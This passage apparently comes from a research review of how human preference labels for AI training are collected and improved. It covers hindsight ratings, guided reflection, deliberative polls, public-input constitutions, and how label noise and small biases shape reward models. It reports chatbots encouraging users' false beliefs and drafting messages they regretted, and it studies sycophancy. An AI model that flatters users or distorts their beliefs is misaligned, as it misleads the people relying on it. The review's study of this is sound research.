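The drop in trust is weak evidence. It was the only statistically significant result among the five qualities compared, and it would not be significant after correcting for five tests. All 29 changes in clarity were downward too, yet the p-value was 0.068. If those changes had been independent, the p-value would have been tiny, so a few participants probably account for most of them. The study also had no control group that rated the conversations again without a related event. If first ratings were close to the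 top of the five-point scale, even random changes would mostly be downward.

Other studies also find that first impressions fade. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were at first 0.86 standard deviations more willing to recommend the experience than a control group, but the gap was 0.32 two weeks later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that sought a relationship with users put them in a slightly better mood than chatbots that avoided one. A label given during the conversation would reflect that mood, but the relationship-seeking chatbots brought no lasting benefit to users' wellbeing.

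The largest dataset comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to find conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, such as those where Claude wrote a complete script for a breakup message. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, but ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or judgment. Some immediately regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

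This comparison does not follow the same people over time, and some of the difference comes from the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the language model looked for. A third result complicates the case for hindsight, because people can live through the consequences of bad advice without recognizing it as bad. Users who had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

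### More time, better tools and written reasons

Developers can seldom wait to see the consequences, so it would be more practical to give annotators better conditions when they make their judgments. Experiments that vary these conditions mostly involve tasks other than preference labeling, and their results are mixed.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources, and those with enough time did better on all three. But among people with enough time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The people with a model may have relied on it instead of examining the sources.

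Fact-checking tools can speed up judgments without making them more accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI answers were true, using either a PDF document alone or one of two automated tools for finding supporting information. Both tools made people faster, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Skywork's annotators, by contrast, produced much more useful labels when they had search and AI tools. One likely reason is that Skywork compared using those tools with having no source, whereas everyone in the newer experiment had a source to check.

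Time to think can also change which considerations people use. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Some had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait 15 seconds and write a short justification. Those who waited relied more on the literal text of the rule. Suppose a park bans vehicles and an ambulance drives in to reach a patient. A hurried person might say this doesn't break the rule, because the ban was never meant for ambulances, while a person who waits might say it does, because an ambulance is a vehicle. It isn't clear that the slower answer is better. The experiment can't show whether the delay or the written justification caused the difference, because the same people had both.

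### A guided dialogue

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) made the most direct attempt to build reflection into labeling. They wanted to predict each person's own judgments rather than an average over many people, and assumed that people often work out what they think only when they have to explain it.

In one system, the user first names a value, such as respect. The system groups similar recordings of a simulated character's behavior and shows a typical recording from each group. The user says whether the behavior is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others that might matter. The user responds to both and can revise the earlier answers if the suggestions have changed their mind.

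The system next looks for a recording it can't classify. The language model estimates the probability that the user would call a behavior respectful (p₁) or disrespectful (p₀), and the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

The uncertainty is 0.2 when the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 when it assigns 0.5 to each. The user judges the most uncertain case and explains the judgment. The language model then uses the whole conversation to predict how the user would judge new cases, acting as a personal reward model.

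Blair and colleagues tested the system, which ran on GPT-3.5, with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a farming game behaved respectfully as it picked apples on land divided into four orchards with different owners. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, everyone labeled 50 cases. The researchers used 20 to test the predictions and up to 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison. Another comparison system collected the user's explanations of examples chosen the same way, but offered no guesses or suggestions.

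| Method | Correct predictions, farming game | Correct predictions, car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Guided dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farming figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue improved predictions by 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27). In the farming game, where people disagreed more about what respect requires, the dialogue also gave more accurate predictions than the network trained on the person's own labels, although the dialogue had used only four examples.

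In the car dilemmas, plain labels did better and took less time. The dialogue lasted 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes at the participants' labeling speed. A network trained on those 30 labels was right 79% of the time. People agreed more about these dilemmas, and the network received each one as a list of 26 numbers, which probably made the pattern easier to learn.

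Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. The dialogue also gave the language model more text about what each person thought, which could have improved its predictions even if nobody had reconsidered. Only seven people in the first study and one in the second went back to revise their answers. The researchers note that the dialogue helped even when participants' opinions were fixed, which suggests that much of the benefit came from clearer communication.

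The experiment also does not show that reflection changed anyone's labels. Everyone had the dialogue before labeling, so there are no labels made without it to compare. The labels the system had to predict were also quick judgments, taking about 16 seconds each in the farming game and 14 in the car dilemmas. A stronger test would have some people label without the dialogue, then ask both groups which labels they still endorsed after learning more.

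In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The suggestions may have helped them reflect, as intended, or participants may simply have adopted ideas the language model supplied. Kanwal and Tran treat every method of asking about preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form, and a dialogue that proposes new criteria is a stronger intervention than a button. The objection to Harsanyi and Rawls also applies here in practice, because whoever writes the system's instructions influences which considerations people think about.

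Answering questions beforehand may also make people review a response less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who had answered a chatbot's clarifying questions spent less time reviewing its response, whether or not it broke the constraints they had set. They may have assumed that the chatbot would provide what they wanted because it had asked.

### The case for quick labels

A quick look is often enough to judge plain differences in quality, so spending twenty minutes reflecting on every pair would waste most of the effort on these easy cases. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, strong preferences seemed more stable than slight ones. In the shopping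 study, the more truthful chatbot's ratings barely changed once customers knew the outcome, so Liang and colleagues' results support immediate feedback when the answers are honest.

More thinking can also make a judgment worse. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments usually come from fast intuitions and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. In the choice blindness experiments, people gave reasons for options they had never chosen. Wu cites follow-up studies in which this changed their preferences. People who had received the wrong photograph later leaned towards the face they had rejected, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed shifted their voting intentions. Asking an annotator to defend a label could therefore make her more attached to it, even if it was a misclick.

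Reflection might produce a more stable preference, but people can consistently hold a bad judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on how people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A user who has only had flattering feedback on her writing may sincerely prefer it, give sensible reasons and choose it again next year, without ever having seen how a frank reader could help her.

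## Does group deliberation produce better judgments than separate labels?

Someone who reflects alone has only her own knowledge and objections. Another person may know that a policy has changed, or may have followed the kind of advice she is about to endorse and regretted it. Deliberative elicitation tries to draw on what others know by collecting people's judgments after they have received information and discussed or reflected on reasons. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that the most powerful AI systems should pursue the futures that people favor after deliberating.

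### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. It estimates what people would think about a subject if they had considered it, which respondents to an ordinary poll may never have done. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held one on AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked.

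The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people and asked whether they would join a series of online discussions. About 5,500 were interested. The organizers invited roughly 4,000 of them and assigned the other 1,500 to a control group that would only answer surveys. Of those invited, 1,545 deliberated, and 1,108 people in the control group completed both surveys. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up, not the random sample of the population that a deliberative poll ideally starts from, so the firm weighted the results to match each country's population on traits such as age and education.

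Participants received a briefing, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Over a weekend they discussed the proposals in small video groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who had not volunteered to talk, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for all the groups. Participants then took the survey again. They did not have to reach agreement, so the result is a set of individual judgments.

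| | Typical labeling task | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Contractors, crowdworkers or specialists | A sample meant to represent the public |
| Question | Which of these answers is better? | What should chatbots be allowed to do? |
| Information | Guidelines, sometimes web search | A balanced briefing and experts' answers |
| Contact with others | Usually none | Moderated discussion |
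| Time | Seconds or minutes per item | A weekend for a few dozen proposals |
| Output | Choices that can train a reward model | Ratings of policies before and after |

Before a developer can train a reward model on a finding that people want chatbots to ask permission to use their data, someone has to decide what the finding implies for particular answers.

### What changed in the chatbot poll

The clearest shift was on a privacy proposal that would let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. Among American participants, opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%, support fell from 43.7% to 34.0%, and the share who did not know fell from 10.4% to 3.9%. The table shows the change in average rating on a 0-to-10 scale, with the control group's change calculated from the other two figures.

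| Country | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not statistically significant) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, people who never deliberated also showed a drop about half as large. They may have followed the news, or thought about the subject because the first survey had raised it.

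Chang and colleagues compared how the two groups' answers changed on 36 survey questions in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven in total. The weekend therefore changed some opinions, but on most questions it had no detectable effect beyond that of being surveyed twice. The researchers argue that an opinion someone keeps after hearing the counterarguments is also a considered judgment. That is reasonable, although a participant who paid no attention would also give the same answer twice.

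Some of the German shifts may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. In five of the eight significant shifts, participants started significantly above or below the control group and then moved towards it. For example, they initially rated the use of the user's national organizations as a main source of information at 5.32, compared with 6.02 in the control group, and their rating then rose by 1.01 points more than the control group's. Regression to the mean can't explain the Brazilian result on past conversations, because participants there started below the control group and moved further away from it.

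The control group received no briefing and heard no experts, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole weekend and can't show how much discussion contributed. Participation also differed between the groups. Of the people invited to deliberate, 39% took part, while 74% of the control group finished. Those who gave up a weekend may have been more willing to change their minds.

It is also unclear how long the new opinions last. Fishkin, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, used a one-year follow-up of another large deliberation to study whether people's considered judgments influenced their votes. A similar follow-up of a deliberation about chatbots would show whether deliberated judgments are more stable than quick labels, which people often change when asked again.

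Stanford has run further polls on AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing, with control groups of 273 and 67 people. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft and four other companies.

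Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in that forum favored agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents for medical and financial tasks, but were more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of inferring them from location or language. Annotators who choose between two finished answers cannot state such conditions.

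### Public input with little or no discussion

AI developers have also consulted the public with much less contact between participants. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a language model uses to critique and compare answers during training. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers used the votes to select statements, combined and rewrote them as principles, and used them to train a model.

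A participant who disagrees with a statement can vote against it or submit a rival, but she can't ask its author for a reason or hear a reply to her own reasons. The votes show where people already agree, but not whether they would still agree after hearing an objection. Accounts of public participation can blur the difference between voting and discussion. In Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, for example, Alice Siu of Stanford's lab describes Anthropic's project as similar to the lab's own forums.

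The voting also needs a rule for choosing winners. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern the model for everyone. Halpern and colleagues argue that a constitution combines conflicting preferences just as a reward model does, but at the level of principles.

OpenAI's project, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), was closer to ordinary preference labeling. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They worked separately, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good answer. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and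 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it seems, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI adopted some changes based on the disagreements and rejected others, but it did not ask participants whether the proposed rules reflected what they meant. It also acknowledges that people judged each case in isolation, so someone could approve an erotic story without considering how the same rule might affect children. OpenAI concluded that it needed more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. The changes it adopted could still affect its models, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

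In STELA, a 2024 study by Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants in the United States discussed examples of a chatbot's behavior in small facilitated groups. The researchers turned the participants' views into rules, had participants review them, and compared them with rules that developers had written. The discussions could bring out concerns that developers had missed, but because each community met separately, they did less to test those concerns against other communities' objections.

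Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, tried to find the reasons behind people's choices. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about an abortion. After each interview, it wrote a short "value card" describing what the person thought the AI should pay attention to. Participants later compared other people's cards and judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", a network showing which values participants considered wiser in each situation.

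About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a process that produces poor judgments. Participants saw one another's values but discussed them only with a chatbot, and the chatbot could have influenced how they described their own values.

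All three of the moral graph's developers also contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which makes a broader argument for collecting reasons. In it, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference ordering can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way, but not that the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about human dignity. As a result, a disagreement that people could argue about looks like a difference in taste. They accept that richer models of value are still mostly theoretical.

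A more recent project, Engaged California, combines a survey with discussion. The Los Angeles Times' enthusiastic opinion article *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey on AI's economic effects, open to all residents, and video discussions planned for June among a random, representative group. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the most support, including holding AI companies responsible for harm they cause. The results are meant to guide state policy rather than train a model.

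| Project | Did participants get a briefing? | Did they see others' views? | Did they talk to each other? | Did the result train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford poll (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | No | Yes, as statements | No | Yes |
| STELA (2024) | Examples of chatbot behavior | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moral graph (2024) | No | Yes, as value cards | No | No |
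| OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | No | No | No | Indirectly, through the Model Spec |
| Engaged California (2026) | In the discussions | In the discussions | In the discussions | No |

In the two projects that affected a model, participants did not talk to each other.

### Experiments with discussion

The strongest evidence that discussion can improve judgments comes from questions with correct answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on group answers. The average of the group answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the individual ones. Averaging only four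 group answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual estimates.

People influenced only the members of their own group, so different groups' mistakes could still cancel out. Discussion also lets people explain how they reached a number. If someone reasons that the tower is about as tall as a 100-story building, the others can check that reasoning, whereas the students in the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues saw only one another's estimates.

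Discussion also improved accuracy in experiments with annotators. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) paired crowdworkers who disagreed and had them argue by text chat. When the task was to decide which facts a sentence stated about a person, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. An earlier system, in which workers only read a written argument for the other side, raised it by 6.8 points. In a task based on the word game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Such a large improvement is plausible when a mistake is obvious once someone points it out.

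Discussion resolves some disagreements more easily than others. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowdworkers discuss disputed items in one objective task and one subjective task. Discussion could improve accuracy, but whether workers came to agree depended on how much they disagreed at first, why they disagreed, and how good the discussion was. Discussion could also help developers tell errors from differences in values, which separate labels leave unresolved. If two annotators still disagree after explaining their reasons, carelessness is less likely to be the cause.

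On moral questions, researchers can measure agreement but not accuracy. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another to judge controversial actions, then discuss them in groups of three. Groups that reached consensus often contained people who held extreme views with low confidence, along with someone who was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's judgment. They may have helped the others see both sides, or the others may have deferred to whoever seemed surest.

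The Habermas Machine replaces the conversation with a language model. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The model drafts several statements intended to win broad support, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then selects one. Members criticize the selected statement, and the system revises it using their comments.

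Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage is modest, and the mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased, and their opinions tended to converge afterwards. The successful statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as to the majority's view. But participants never spoke to each other directly, and the experiment doesn't show that the views they converged on were better than those they started with.

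### Correction and influence

Discussion helps when one person knows something that the others can check. In the table-reading experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught only 31% of the hardest errors, so a majority vote of five would catch 18%. If five people instead talk, and anyone who spots an error can show the others where it is, the group catches every error that at least one member spots. That would be 84% of the hardest errors if members spot them independently.

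Discussion can also spread mistakes. Suppose each of five people independently has a 10% chance of confidently reporting an error that isn't there. A majority vote would accept a false report less than 1% of the time. If the others always believed the confident person, the group would accept a false report 41% of the time. Whether discussion improves a label therefore depends on whether good arguments persuade people more reliably than bad ones. They probably do when the group can look up a disputed date, but that is less certain when the group is judging whether a joke is cruel.

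Even when discussion improves each label, it reduces the number of independent ones. If 100 annotators meet in 20 groups and the members of each group all agree on a label, the developer has at most 20 independent judgments. Recording each person's label before and after the discussion preserves the original 100 and shows who changed their mind.

Deliberation can also make groups more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, reports an experiment with about 60 Colorado residents from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The residents of each city met separately to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the liberal groups were more liberal, the conservative groups were more conservative, and opinions within groups varied less. One explanation is that most of the new arguments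 people hear in a like-minded group support what they already believe.

Supporters of deliberative polls reply that their design avoids these conditions. They mix people with different views, provide arguments on both sides, do not ask the group for a verdict, and collect final opinions individually. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) tested this defense in *Deliberative Distortions?*, using 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. They found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more alike, more extreme or closer to the views of socially advantaged members. If anything, the groups became slightly more moderate.

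This is good evidence that moderated groups do not usually polarize, although Fishkin, who created the method, was one of the researchers. It is weaker evidence about the influence of confident speakers, because the study looked for domination by comparing advantaged groups, such as men or people with more education, with everyone else. Persuasive people could pull their discussion groups in opposite directions without causing any overall movement towards the views of the advantaged. Software that limits speaking time should help, but a person can be influential without speaking for long.

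*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some evidence that arguments matter too. It links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization can miss such changes. This association does not rule out that people who argue well also tend to be persuasive for other reasons.

Every group reads the same briefing, so good moderation can't remove the influence of whoever writes it. If the briefing leaves out an important objection, all the groups may miss it, and averaging their judgments will not correct the omission. An advisory committee reviewed the materials for the chatbot poll, which makes an obvious slant less likely. After the event, more participants in all four countries thought that AI had a positive impact, including 74.6% in Spain, up from 65.8%. This result is favorable to Meta, which develops AI chatbots.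 But participants did not simply absorb a favorable message, since the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, from 57.3% to 69.0%.

Separate surveys have a similar problem, since the person who writes the questions also influences the answers. The essay *AI Mediation for Deliberation* notes that polls can be sensitive to wording and don't let people discuss different views. It also notes that focus groups are too small to be representative and are prone to biases in group discussion. Deliberative polls reduce some of these problems, but the person who writes the briefing has more ways to influence participants than someone who writes a single question.

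People may still disagree after a good discussion, and the method of counting can then decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options. C wins if options get points for each position in a ranking, A wins if the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated, and B wins under a method based on head-to-head majorities. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could learn from citizens' assemblies how to choose a representative group, but even a perfectly representative group would need one of these rules.

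### Training on deliberated judgments

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models on labels from group deliberation and on separate labels. In the closest study, Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues trained two models by the same method, one with the public's constitution and one with Anthropic's. The model trained with the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

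That result shows a developer can use public input without making a model less capable. It doesn't show that deliberation helps, since the public voted without discussing anything. Four of the researchers also turned the public's statements into the final principles, so the two constitutions differed in more than who supplied the ideas. *C3AI* (2025) adds that nobody had yet examined how closely such a model follows each principle in its constitution, which makes it hard to trace the lower bias to anything specific the public asked for.

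A direct test would assign similar people to label the same pairs of answers in one of three ways: alone, alone after reading a briefing, or after both a briefing and a discussion. The second group is necessary because the briefing alone might account for most of any improvement. Researchers would then train the same starting model on each set of labels and compare the resulting models. Bansal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on comparisons looked better when people evaluated it with comparisons, and quick votes could similarly favor the model trained on quick labels. Factual accuracy and users' ratings after they had acted on the advice would be fairer measures.

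The time required may explain why nobody has done this. If each participant in the chatbot poll spent ten hours on it, the event took about 15,000 hours and produced judgments on 38 proposals. In that time, annotators could give more than 900,000 preference labels at one minute each. It would be more practical for developers to have a group deliberate about a few general rules, then have annotators or a language model apply them to individual answers. But a rule such as "ask before using personal data" leaves many cases open, and those would have to be decided after the deliberation had ended.

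## What do flawed labels do to the trained model?

Deliberation costs far more than ordinary labeling, so a developer deciding whether to pay for it needs to know how much harm ordinary labels do. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors favor the same kind of answer. Random errors mostly make a reward model less certain, but if annotators share a slight preference for one kind of answer, training can make that kind much more common.

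### Random errors

Wu, who ran the choice blindness experiment, also tested how reward models respond to reversed labels. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and the other with about 2 billion. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels.

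The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, changed much less. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the narrower score gap.

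A smaller gap is not necessarily a problem. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, which implies a gap of 1.10. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowers the share to 70% and the gap to 0.85, and reversing 30% lowers them to 60% and 0.41, but A still scores higher. A developer could also compensate for smaller gaps by lowering β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because halving every reward score has the same effect as doubling β.

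Changes in how the model ranks responses matter more. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model disagreed with the one trained on unaltered labels about which response was better in 11% of test pairs, and with 30% reversed it disagreed in 20%. Two models trained on the same labels would also disagree on some pairs. But the correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% reversed, so the model apparently relied more on length as the labels became less informative.

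The damage was much greater when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. Both reward models lost nearly all of their signal, and the smaller one disagreed with the unaltered model on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. Annotators are least sure about close pairs, so Wu concludes that realistic errors do more harm than random ones. But an annotator who guesses on a close pair is wrong only half the time, while Wu reversed every close pair. That is a systematic error, which teaches the model the opposite of whatever usually decides a close call.

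Wu also tested whether worse reward models lead to worse answers, using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick among them, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selection improved the answers, and with 50% reversed it was no better than picking at random. Each reward model's own scores for its picks still rose with N, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimization. They would rise for any scorer, though, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight.

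The main limit of this test is that the judge was trained on the same dataset, so it shares any mistakes the original annotators made. Those may be common, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers only about 63% of the time, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the dataset's labels are noisy. If the original labels favored long answers, the judge would too. The test therefore measures how far the corrupted reward models depart from the original labels, which is not quite the same as whether people would find the answers worse.

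Other studies find that training tolerates a moderate amount of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that, in tests on four datasets, reward models were largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing is right half the time. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Reversing labels also moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%, which made the models less overconfident.

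In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's score on RewardBench fell only from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random label noise. With 100% noise, the score was near chance, which suggests that the researchers replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. A random label matches the original about half the time, so 25% noise of this kind would reverse only about one label in eight.

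In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested finished language models on summarization and dialogue. They used a large reward model as the standard of quality, generated labels from it, and added errors. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above the starting model's. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, 10 more points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it slightly worse when the labels were completely random. Because the same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, the "correct" answer was always clear, which it often isn't with people.

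These results give a rough idea of how much harm non-attitudes do. If 40% of labels are random, about half of those will match the developer's standard, so the effect should resemble reversing 20% of labels at random. That would waste money and weaken the reward model, but probably not ruin it.

Real labeling errors depend on the pair of responses being compared, so they can teach a reward model a false pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated such errors by making some labels more likely to be reversed than others, depending on features of the pair. Language models trained on these labels with direct preference optimization or a related method, SimPO, got worse quickly as the number of reversals increased.

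### How a small bias grows

The training objective described in the first section, reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ πref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here πref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward score, and π(y) is its probability after training. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

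Training can turn a slight preference among annotators into a stronger one in the model. Suppose a chatbot can give either flattering or plain answers of otherwise equal quality, and annotators prefer the flattering ones 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for a flattering answer is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If 20% of the starting model's answers are flattering, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.86, so 65% of the trained model's answers are flattering.

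The result depends heavily on β.

| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Random errors would make this bias smaller. Reversing 10% of the labels at random turns 55–45 into 54–46, and with β at 0.1 the share of flattering answers falls from 65% to 55%. Collecting more labels would not reduce it. A 55–45 split in 100 comparisons could easily be chance, and the reward model might not learn it, but in 10,000 comparisons the split is unmistakable.

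A bonus of 0.20 matters little when annotators clearly prefer one answer for another reason. If they choose a correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time, the reward gap is 1.10, and flattery in the wrong answer only reduces it to 0.90. With β at 0.1, training still raises the odds of the correct answer about 8,000-fold. The bonus matters mainly when annotators otherwise like two answers equally, which can happen with a correct answer and a wrong one if they can't tell which is which.

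This idealized example assumes that the reward model learns the bonus exactly and gives it to every flattering answer, that the two kinds of answer are otherwise equal, and that training reaches the exact solution. In practice, reward models are imperfect, training usually stops earlier, and developers combine several reward signals, so the 65% shouldn't be read as a forecast. Calling the 55–45 split a bias also assumes that the developer doesn't want flattery. If the aim were to give people whatever they enjoy reading, the labels would be correct.

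### Labels that favor agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. The researchers had a language model describe the differences between responses, then estimated which differences predicted the annotators' choices. Other things being equal, annotators were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs or biases, and this was consistently among the best predictors. They also favored truthful responses, so the data rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

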